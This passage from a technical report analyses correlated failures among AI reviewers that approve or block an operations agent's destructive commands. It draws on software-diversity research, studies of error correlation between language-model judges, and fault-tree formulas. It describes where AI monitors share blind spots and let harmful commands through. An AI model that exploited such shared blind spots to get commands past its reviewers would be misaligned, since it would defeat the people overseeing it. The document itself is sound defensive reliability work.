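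In a common-cause failure, two or more components fail because of a single cause, though not necessarily in the same way. For example, an expired certificate might stop the nightly backup and also cut the first reviewer off from the database's documentation, so that it judges commands without knowing what the tables contain.

In a common-mode failure, components fail in the same way. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, use the term for programs that give identical wrong outputs for the same input. Two reviewers that both approve a command to cancel paid bookings have failed in the same mode, even if their reasons differ. Ghanem and Al-Bander instead call a miss "common-mode" when both parties fail for the same reason.

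In a cascading failure, one component's failure causes another to fail. For example, one reviewer might wrongly mark a command as "checked, safe" in the task record, and a second reviewer might approve the command because of that note.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second would stop the cascade but would do nothing about the certificate. The log may not show which remedy the company needs, because reviewers can only approve or block a command, and any two that miss one leave the same record. To choose a remedy, somebody has to find out why each reviewer approved the command.

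### What an agent and its barriers can share

Ghanem and Al-Bander list the technical components whose failures an AI system inherits: the foundation model, the data used to fine-tune and align it, the tools and connectors, the filters around the model, and the host. Instructions, input text, credentials and specifications also belong on the list. The examples below apply the full list to the operations agent.

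| Shared item | How it can defeat both the agent and a barrier | Question for the design review |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The agent writes a command that cancels too many bookings, and the reviewer misreads it in the same way | Which model does each component call, including when its usual model is unavailable? |
| Training data | Models from two developers have both learned from public tutorials that a risky clean-up command is harmless | Do the models give the same wrong answers to questions about this company's systems? |
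| Prompt or policy | The policy calls all "temporary" tables safe to delete, so the agent deletes one that holds live data and the reviewer approves | Which passages appear in both sets of instructions, and who checked them? |
| Input text | A support ticket calls the production database a test copy, and both models accept this | Which facts does the reviewer check against the system itself? |
| Tool connector | The connector returns only the first 1,000 rows, so both models underestimate what a command will delete | If this connector returned wrong data, which component would detect it? |
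| Host | An overloaded server makes the agent repeat a deletion and makes the reviewer time out, after which the command runs unreviewed | What happens to a command when the reviewer does not answer? |
| Credential | One token can change the data, the review settings and the backups | What could someone who held only this credential change? |
| Specification | The rule says to delete "inactive" customers without defining the word, so the agent deletes seasonal customers and the reviewer confirms that it followed the rule | Could two careful people read this requirement differently? |

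The base model and the training data need separate rows because buying the second reviewer from another developer changes the base model but may hardly change the training data. The question about the base model mentions unavailability because a service may send requests to a substitute model during an outage. Two reviewers that normally use different models could then be using the same one without anyone having decided this.

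Some answers will be unknown, especially about training data. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's rule, components do not count as independent unless they are shown to be, as in layers of protection analysis.

The specification is the hardest item to separate. Two reviewers can use different models, hosts and credentials, but both must enforce the same idea of what the company wants to keep. If that idea is wrong, a third reviewer will enforce the same mistake. Only someone who questions the requirement itself is likely to find the mistake, such as an employee who knows that some customers book once every three summers.

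### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced the same question long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority's answer. Aircraft makers used a two-program form of the idea. On the Airbus A310, for example, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much for too long. The expected benefits depended on the assumption that programs written independently would also fail independently.

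Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in a study published in 1986. Students wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program takes simulated radar reflections, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. All the students worked from one specification, which the researchers had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Each version had a different set of test cases, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

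They then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs per input with those of a reference program. Any discrepancy counted as a failure. The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%.

If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 127 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and on two of those, eight versions failed together. The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

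Versions from different universities also failed together. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine version failed on all of them. The Irvine version failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs overall, so if the two failed independently, we would expect less than one shared failure.

Some of the mistakes were ordinary gaps in reasoning. A program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the rest of their code differed. The first version still failed on all 37 inputs where the second failed. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone. They also suggest that ordinary testing removes random, individual mistakes and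 leaves the shared ones.

Redundancy still helped a great deal. On average, a majority vote among three versions failed on about 40 inputs per million, compared with 700 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 1 per million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that reliability varied widely around these averages, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

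### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped propose N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the experiment as a test of the method. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the programming process was casual, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited a UCLA experiment with a stricter process, in which identical faults had been rare.

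Knight and Leveson answered that their versions failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. The 200 cases only determined which versions entered the study, after the students had done their own testing. UCLA's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left its programmers less room to differ. Most importantly, they replied that UCLA had counted identical faults, whereas independence concerns failures on the same input, which different faults can also cause. In the Knight and Leveson programs, many of the faults behind the coincident failures looked unrelated. According to the reply, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics also rejected independence after running 20 other programs on 921,000 inputs for *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

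The critics were right that a few hundred lines of student code may not represent industrial software, and Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the one program they studied. But a better development process might leave fewer faults without making the remaining failures independent. The critics needed to count coincident failures in software developed with such a process, and they had not done so.

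In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. They found 429 coincident failures, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. They traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had used the same specification and considered it unambiguous in the places where their programmers went wrong.

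### Why separately built versions fail together

Eckhardt and Lee gave a mathematical explanation that doesn't require the programmers to communicate or copy anything. They imagine all the programs that different teams might write to one specification. For each input *x*, let *d*(*x*) be the fraction of those programs that fail on it. This is the difficulty of the input. The derivation is short:

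1. Choose one program and one input at random. The probability of failure is the average difficulty, E[*d*].
2. Now choose two programs independently and give both of them the same input *x*. Each fails with probability *d*(*x*), so both fail with probability *d*(*x*)².
3. Average this over all the inputs that the system will meet. The probability that both fail is E[*d*²].
4. The variance of *d* is defined as E[*d*²] − (E[*d*])², so

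P(both fail) = (E[*d*])² + Var(*d*).

Multiplying the two failure rates gives only the first term and leaves out the variance, which is never negative and is zero only if practically all inputs are equally difficult. By step 2, the two programs fail independently on any single input. Their failures are dependent when the input varies, because a failure of the first program is evidence that the input is hard, and the second program is then more likely to fail too.

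An extreme example has two classes of input. Ninety per cent are easy and defeat no program (*d* = 0), while ten per cent are hard and defeat every program (*d* = 1). The average failure rate is 0.1. The probability that two programs both fail is

0.9 × 0² + 0.1 × 1² = 0.1,

compared with the 0.01 that comes from multiplying. If destructive commands followed this pattern, the company's second reviewer would catch 90% of them when tested alone, yet it would catch none of those that the first had missed. A milder pattern still matters. If reviewers miss 5% of the easier four fifths of commands and 30% of the rest, the average miss rate is again 0.1, and both miss a command with probability 0.02, twice the multiplied figure.

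Multiplying reviewers' miss rates can produce a larger error when those rates are very low. If two reviewers always miss the same 1 command in 100, multiplying understates their joint miss rate by a factor of 100, compared with a factor of 10 if they miss the same 1 in 10. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five possible inputs, where the average program fails with probability 0.0058. Two programs fail together with probability 0.0037, more than 100 times the 0.000034 obtained by multiplying.

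In the extreme example, extra reviewers with a veto would not stop any more destructive commands. A majority vote can even do worse than a single reviewer. On a command that 60% of possible reviewers would miss, one reviewer fails 60% of the time and a majority vote among three fails 64.8%. Eckhardt and Lee show that when a system meets enough such inputs, adding versions to a majority vote can make it less reliable overall.

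The formula also applies to repeated calls to one language model, because the model's answers may vary between runs. Here *d*(*x*) is the fraction of runs in which the model misses command *x*. Two separate runs both miss a command 25% of the time if the model misses it in half of its runs, and 81% of the time if the model misses it in nine runs out of ten. A second run therefore helps least with the commands that the model misses most often.

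Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over pairs of programs chosen at random. Two particular programs may fail on entirely separate inputs, so the company cannot use the theorem to determine how dependent its own two reviewers are.

### When the reviewers find different commands difficult

The theorem assumes that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If one team has to use method A and another has to use method B, for instance with different programming languages or test procedures, each method has its own difficulty function. For a given input, both programs fail with probability *d*ᴬ(*x*) × *d*ᴮ(*x*), and the average over inputs is

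P(both fail) = E[*d*ᴬ] × E[*d*ᴮ] + Cov(*d*ᴬ, *d*ᴮ).

For two different reviewers, the covariance of their miss rates across commands replaces the variance, and unlike a variance it can be negative. Suppose reviewer A misses all destructive commands in database migrations and no others, while reviewer B does the same with shell scripts. If each kind makes up a tenth of destructive commands and no command is both, each reviewer has a miss rate of 0.1. Multiplying these rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.01, which is too pessimistic because no destructive command gets past both reviewers.

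A negative correlation is possible in theory but hard to rely on. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from two sets of experimental data. It was positive in Knight and Leveson's programs and negative in a second experiment, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that nobody could currently justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. However, they expect different methods to have at least somewhat different hard inputs, which makes a pair built by different methods better than a pair built by one method if the individual failure rates are the same.

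That last condition matters because the more unusual reviewer may also be the weaker one. Suppose a good reviewer misses half of the hardest tenth of commands and nothing else, for an overall miss rate of 0.05. Adding a second reviewer of the same type would give a joint miss rate of 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025. Adding a much weaker reviewer that misses 40% of commands, whatever their difficulty, would give a lower joint rate of 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. If the weaker reviewer missed 60%, the joint rate would be 0.03, and the company would do better to buy a second copy of the good reviewer.

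Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the same reasoning to hardware whose chance of failure varies with its operating environment. This matters for barriers that never read the same text, such as a reviewer and a backup system. During a large migration, the reviewer may face unusually long commands while the backup falls behind the changes in the data. If each fails more often in those weeks, the company will lose more data than their average failure rates over the year suggest, even if they share no fault.

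### The premise that fails when an analyst multiplies

An analyst who multiplies the miss rates of two AI reviewers assumes that the second reviewer catches the first one's misses as often as it catches destructive commands in general. This is usually false, because a disproportionate number of the commands that the first reviewer misses are hard to catch.

Separate teams, vendors and prompts do not make reviewers' failures independent. At best they make the failures conditionally independent for each command, which is the favourable case that Eckhardt and Lee's result starts from. Removing every shared item in the table would not be enough either. Ghanem and Al-Bander's model gives zero correlation when two systems share no components, but they describe this as an assumption of the model, since such reviewers can still miss the same hard inputs. They expect the same kind of correlation between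 an AI system and a human reviewer.

The company could sort commands by difficulty, multiply the two reviewers' failure rates within each group, and average the results, weighted by how common each group is. In the extreme example, this gives the correct answer of 0.1. The method works only if the groups capture what makes a command hard. If difficulty still varies within a group and both reviewers struggle with the same commands, the estimate will again be too low.

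Counting the commands that both reviewers miss avoids the need to assume that they fail independently. If the first reviewer misses 100 of 1,000 realistic destructive commands and the second misses 40 of those 100, the joint miss rate is about 0.04, whatever the reasons for the overlap. Such a count is infeasible for software that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for such software, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments. Reviewers that each miss 1 command in 10 fail often enough to be tested together, so a company can measure their joint miss rate instead of guessing it by multiplying their separate rates.

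## Measured error correlation between language models

Until the company has counted the commands that both its reviewers miss, it may want an estimate from published research. Several groups have measured how often language models fail together, but they report different quantities, most of which cannot be used directly in a fault tree.

### Four measures

Suppose two models answer the same questions. A study might report any of the following:

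- agreement, the share of questions on which the models give the same answer, right or wrong;
- agreement when both are wrong, the share of their shared failures on which they give the same wrong answer;
- the correlation of their error indicators, which scores each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then correlates the two lists of scores;
- the joint failure rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong.

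Agreement is the least useful measure of error correlation because accurate models agree whenever they are both right. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) gives the rate at which two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would agree if their errors were independent. With two possible answers, this rate is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

| Accuracy of each model | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement if errors are independent |
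|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 58% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 82% |
| 99% | 98.01% | 0.01% | 98.02% |

Agreement also changes little when the number of commands that both reviewers miss, which is what an analyst cares about, changes a lot. Suppose each reviewer misses 100 of 1,000 destructive commands. If the misses are independent, both reviewers miss 10 commands and they agree on 820. If both miss 40, they agree on 880. Agreement rises only from 82% to 88%, while four times as many commands get past both reviewers and the error correlation rises from 0 to 0.33.

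The rate at which two models agree when both are wrong is not a useful measure for reviewers that can only approve or block. Approval is the only wrong verdict on a destructive command, so two reviewers that are both wrong always agree. The fault tree requires the joint failure rate, which is the fraction of destructive commands that both reviewers approve.

### Hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions

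*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. It used answers from two public leaderboards. The Hugging Face leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten possible answers. Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four possible answers. When both models were wrong, they chose the same answer an average of 42.3% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM. If each had picked at random among the wrong answers, they would have agreed 12.7% of the time on Hugging Face and a third of the time on HELM.

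Some pairs of models made the same errors for an obvious reason. Two Llama models, one of which Meta had built on a close relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87%, and the researchers knew of no published connection between them. A company that bought one reviewer from each vendor could reasonably have thought it had two different products.

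The 60% figure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. It doesn't measure how often both fail, which could be rare even for a pair that always chose the same wrong answer. Random choice is also a weak baseline. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong answers tempting, so two students who had never met would also choose the same wrong answer more than a third of the time.

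In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs themselves for comparison. The errors of models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

The part of the study closest to AI review used the answers of one model, the judge, as the key for grading the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had given the same wrong answer. Some judges especially inflated the scores of models from their own company.

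### Nine judges on one panel

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation of error indicators and the joint failure rate on the same data. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct.

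Individually, the models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives an effective number of 2.18, so the nine judges were about as informative as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They gave the same wrong answer on 29 of those pairs and split between the two wrong answers on the other 22. Of the panel's 319 unanimous verdicts, those 29 (9.1%) were wrong.

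The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets the best judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although identifying the best judge required the correct answers. Rewording the prompt and making the models' answers more random hardly changed the correlation. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. On a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot responses, the correlation was 0.44.

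An error in this study is an answer that differs from the majority opinion. Kohli chose equal numbers of pairs with low, medium and high disagreement among the human labellers, so some of the models' errors are probably defensible minority readings. About half of the wrong answers on the 51 pairs came from a shared tendency to answer "contradiction". Models and people may use that word differently, but a shared habit of this kind could do real damage among models used as reviewers, for instance if they all took "archive" to mean something harmless.

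Kohli also estimates an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 for people. He drew ten labels at random from the pool for each pair, which treats the labellers as interchangeable, so the estimate does not measure whether particular people tend to make the same mistakes.

### Forecasters and traders

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The error correlations for the three pairs of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. The models might have learned some outcomes in training, so Spiro removed the questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation was 0.77 before the removal and 0.78 on the remaining 414 questions.

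These figures are not comparable with Kohli's 0.39, though they are about twice as large, because both forecasters' errors are calculated from the same outcome, which itself raises the correlation. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have an error correlation of exactly 1, even though they had only a lack of knowledge in common. Spiro compares the models' figures with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on crowds, not from people answering these questions. The study does show that forecasts from three companies' models provided much less than three separate opinions.

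*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. This effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 as the market grew from 5 agents to 40. The ten-agent market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time.

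Each agent saw the market price before it bet, so some of the error correlation could come from copying, which would be a cascading failure. Copying cannot explain all of it, because instances of the same model that answered separately still had an error correlation of 0.59. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and the researchers acknowledge that this may inflate the result.

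They also looked for a cause in how developers train models. Preference tuning is a late stage of training that pushes a model towards answers people prefer. In one family of open models, the error correlation between copies rose after this stage from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. These comparisons support the paper's title for copies of one model, but they don't show that preference tuning makes different companies' models fail alike.

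### Developer, size and accuracy

If the company replaces one of two reviewers with a model from another developer, the error correlation will probably fall, but not to zero. Three of the available measurements use error indicators, so they allow a rough comparison.

| Study and task | Same developer or model | Different developers |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, pairs of sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
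| Begin and colleagues, popular misconceptions | 0.68 | 0.40 |

The middle row comes from *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, in which 21 judge configurations had an effective number of about 2.6. The bottom row compares copies of one model with models from different developers, so the larger gap is unsurprising. In the right-hand column, the figures for three unrelated tasks, with different models, all fall between 0.34 and 0.40. Three studies are too few to treat the figure as a constant, but enough to make zero a poor default.

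Error correlation varies considerably between pairs of models. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different developers, including Claude and Gemini at 0.60. When he kept only the best judge from each developer, the effective number of judges fell from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges made mistakes on the same items.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. On HELM, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 13 points more often if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added 7 points, a shared base architecture added 8, and the same extra accuracy in both models added about 5. Models of similar size also made more similar errors. Mistakes in the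 answer key could explain part of the accuracy effect, since accurate models would tend to give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong.

More accurate reviewers can still be the better choice when their errors are more correlated. Suppose two weak reviewers each miss 30% of destructive commands, and the second misses half of what the first missed. Together they miss 15%. If two strong reviewers each miss 5%, and the second misses 80% of what the first missed, together they miss 4%. The strong pair lets through far fewer commands, although adding the second reviewer helps less than the company expected.

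### Newer models and the review of agents' work

All four main studies used models that developers have since replaced. Spiro used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the prediction market ran on a small model from 2024, and the leaderboards date from the same period. Kohli's panel is somewhat newer but also includes GPT-4o. If accuracy does raise error correlation, the correlation between newer models could be higher than these figures suggest.

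In the most recent measurement, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had five models grade the same 5,003 items, such as whether an essay met a given criterion. Three were language models that reason before answering (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The other two were "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer without reasoning first or writing any text. When the first decision model was confidently wrong, the language models repeated its answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% that would have been expected if their errors were independent. For the second, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same vendors also repeated those errors.

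These percentages cover only the decision models' most confident errors, which are the most likely to be shared. On the graded scales, the models also agreed with one another more than with the human graders, possibly in part because nobody had told the models about the rating conventions.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tests a task closer to checking an agent's work than essay grading is. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by a Claude model (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), then had Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models look for them. When Claude reviewed the work twice, in fresh sessions, 57.3% of the errors went undetected in both reviews. The figure fell to 43.3% when one of the two reviews was by another developer's model.

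The mixed pair did better, but not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come as much from using a stronger reviewer as from using a different one. The lightweight Gemini model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The records may not be fully reliable. Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, and the other same-model reviews have no raw output to check. A program matched findings to planted errors by location and keywords, so it may have counted some correct findings as misses.

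*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) gives another reason not to choose a reviewer merely because it is a different model from the author. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed code by GPT-5.5, it repaired 26 failing programs and broke 5 working ones. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's code, it repaired 3 and broke 13. GPT-5.5 did better reviewing its own code, where it repaired 21 and broke 6. These reviewers could break programs because they were allowed to rewrite the code. A reviewer with only a veto could not have done so, although it might have blocked working programs.

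Research on whole agent runs has mostly measured one judge at a time. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examined 14 AI judges that decided whether web agents had completed their tasks. On average, they accepted 12.4% of failed runs when no other agent had solved the task, but 23% to 26% when at least one other had. GPT-4o's miss rate ranged from 4.7% to 17.9% depending on which agent it judged.

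Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied failures that several agents had a chance to stop. They had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. This is consistent with the agents sharing a blind spot, but it could also mean that no agent had been assigned to check for mistakes. Since every run in the sample had failed, the study cannot show how often such systems catch their mistakes.

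None of these studies measured how often two AI reviewers approve the same destructive command from a working operations agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the beta factor for AI auditors "remains unmeasured".

### The dispute over the baseline

Most of these findings compare what models did with what they would have done if their errors were independent. Jo and colleagues object that researchers have to choose what independence means, and that this choice can determine the result. Nikhil Garg, one of Jo's coauthors, also worked on the leaderboard study by Kim and colleagues.

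Their first experiment reanalyses the two leaderboards. The simplest baseline takes account only of each model's accuracy. Jo and colleagues added the difficulty of each question, using a standard model from educational testing:

P(model *j* answers question *i* correctly) = σ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

Here *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy the question is, *a*ᵢ is how much ability matters for it, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the sum into a probability. After fixing these numbers, the researchers treated the models' answers as independent and looked for any remaining correlation. Most of the excess correlation shrank sharply, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

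This result does not establish that the models are not especially alike and simply find the same questions hard, because the fitting procedure estimates difficulty from the models' own mistakes. If every model in the sample shares a blind spot, the procedure classes those questions as hard, so a very uniform group of models can look independent. The second experiment, which used HELM data, shows this effect. When the researchers fitted the statistical model to OpenAI's systems alone, the correlation between those systems almost disappeared, and it returned as they added other companies' systems.

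More data of the same kind would not settle the matter. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of joint failures, some set of hidden factors would make the failures independent once those factors are known. The analyst therefore has to use knowledge of the models and the task to decide which factors to allow. Jo and colleagues recommend justifying the choice of models, questions and baselines, repeating the analysis with several reasonable baselines, and explaining any disagreement. Their own results for HELM were inconclusive. On Hugging Face, which has a wider range of models, they found clusters that matched the models' origins better than any subject speciality, and concluded that some excess similarity there is real.

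Kohli had also adjusted for difficulty, which he measured by disagreement among people, and got nearly the opposite result. This measure explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. The two findings are compatible because some items are hard for language models but not for people, and a researcher can call this either difficulty or a shared blind spot.

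### The rate that the fault tree needs

A fault tree for the operations agent needs the total rate of joint failure, whatever the cause, so the dispute does not affect it. In the earlier example, where every reviewer misjudged the same tenth of commands, the errors would show no excess correlation against a baseline that includes difficulty, but the company would lose its data just as often. The cause matters when the company chooses a remedy, because a different vendor's model may help with a blind spot but not with a command that no reviewer could judge from the information available.

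The other half of the objection, about the choice of models and items, fully applies to the company. It needs to know how the reviewers' errors correlate on the destructive commands that its own agent issues. If each reviewer wrongly blocks 1% of harmless commands, it raises about 10,000 false alarms a year, compared with the 100 destructive commands it misses. A correlation over all commands would therefore mostly show whether the reviewers raise false alarms together.

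A second reviewer can also add no protection even when its errors have a low correlation with the first reviewer's. Suppose a strong reviewer misses 1% of destructive commands and a weak one misses 20%, including everything the strong one misses. The weak reviewer catches nothing that the strong one misses, yet the correlation between their misses is only 0.20. When two miss rates differ this much, the correlation cannot be close to 1.

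The company also cannot borrow a joint rate from someone else's agent. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates depend on the runs it reads and do not in general carry over from one agent to another. GPT-4o's miss rate nearly quadrupled when the agent changed, and there is little reason to expect the overlap between two reviewers' misses to be steadier.

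Until the company has its own data, it can use published correlations as a provisional range. Trying values from about 0.3 to 0.7 would be more reasonable than assuming zero. To replace these values with its own estimate, the company needs to run both reviewers on every destructive command in its tests, even after one has blocked it, and record both verdicts. Ordinary logs may lack the second verdict, because a system that stops at the first veto never runs the second reviewer.

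## Calculating risk when failures are dependent

An analyst can convert a correlation between two reviewers' error indicators into the joint miss rate that the fault tree needs. If the separate miss rates are p₁ and p₂, the covariance of the indicators is P(both miss) − p₁p₂. The correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

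and for two reviewers with the same miss rate *p*,

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

Multiplying the two miss rates gives p², which leaves out the correlation. In the running example *p* is 0.1, so the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint rate, from 0.01 to 0.019. The provisional range of 0.3 to 0.7 gives 0.037 to 0.073, so the company should expect between 0.37 and 0.73 unrecoverable losses a year, instead of the 0.1 it would expect if the failures were independent.

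Dividing the joint miss rate by *p* gives the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses. This share is *p* + ρ(1 − *p*), or 45% when the correlation ρ is 0.39.

### What the separate rates can and cannot settle

If the company knows nothing about the correlation, the separate rates still limit the answer:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

Two reviewers cannot both miss a command more often than the better one misses it alone. The lower limit on their joint miss rate is zero unless their separate miss rates add up to more than 1. For the company's reviewers, the joint rate can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. The backup fails 1 time in 100, so the chance that all three barriers fail is at most 0.01 per destructive command. The separate failure rates alone are compatible with 0 to 10 unrecoverable losses a year. The one-layer rule in layers of protection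 analysis gave 1 a year because it uses the upper limit for the reviewers but treats the backup as independent.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of limits to an agent with three layers of checks, which cover the agent's plan, the conditions in which it will act, and the execution itself. The agent is safe only if all three layers hold, so the probability of safety is at least the sum of their success rates minus 2. If each layer succeeds 99% of the time, this minimum is 97%, almost the same as the 97.03% found by multiplying the three rates. If all three layers failed on the same tasks, the probability of safety would rise to 99%.

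Overlapping failures therefore help a system that needs every layer to work, and harm one in which any single reviewer can stop the accident. An analyst who applies a formula for one kind of system to the other will get the direction of the error wrong. Bensalem and colleagues also print a formula that is supposed to give a better lower limit on safety by adding the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together, but it omits the case in which all three fail. For three layers that fail on the same 1% of tasks, it gives 100% safety instead of 99%.

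### The effective number

The effective number answers a different question: how many independent reviewers would give as reliable an average verdict as a correlated group? For *n* reviewers with miss rate *p* and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the variance of the average score is

p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Setting this equal to the variance for independent reviewers gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

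At the correlation of 0.39 from the nine-judge study, two reviewers are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, three to 1.7 and nine to 2.2. However many reviewers are added, the equivalent number can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6, so a company with nine such reviewers would gain very little by adding more.

The effective number describes an average, so using it to calculate the probability for an AND gate gives the wrong result. Treating the two reviewers as 1.44 independent ones gives a joint miss rate of 0.1 to the power 1.44, or 0.036, but the correct figure for that correlation is 0.045.

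### Shared causes as common shocks

A correlation shows how much failures overlap, but an engineer who wants to reduce the overlap needs a model of its causes. The most widely used is the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced in 1975. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) explains that the model divides each component's failures into those that happen independently and those in which one event disables the whole redundant group. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of the component's failures that are of the second kind.

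For reviewers, the division applies to the probability of a miss. With probability γ, a common shock makes every reviewer miss the command. Otherwise each reviewer misses it independently with probability *q*. Then

p = γ + (1 − γ)q,

P(both miss) = γ + (1 − γ)q²,

β = γ/p.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this model to an AI agent and the AI that audits it. Every component that the two share, such as the base model, a tool connector or a host, can cause a shock of its own. If the shared components have shock probabilities γ₁, γ₂ and so on, the probability of at least one shock is

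γ = 1 − (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)…

Suppose two reviewers share a model, a connector and a host. Faults in these cause both reviewers to miss 3%, 1% and 0.5% of destructive commands respectively. If the faults are independent, the probability that at least one occurs on a given command is 1 − 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.995 = 4.45%. If each reviewer misses 10% of destructive commands overall, and their other misses are independent, both miss 4.8%. Moving one reviewer to an unrelated model lowers the probability of a shared fault to 1.5%. If each reviewer still misses 10% overall, both miss 2.2%.

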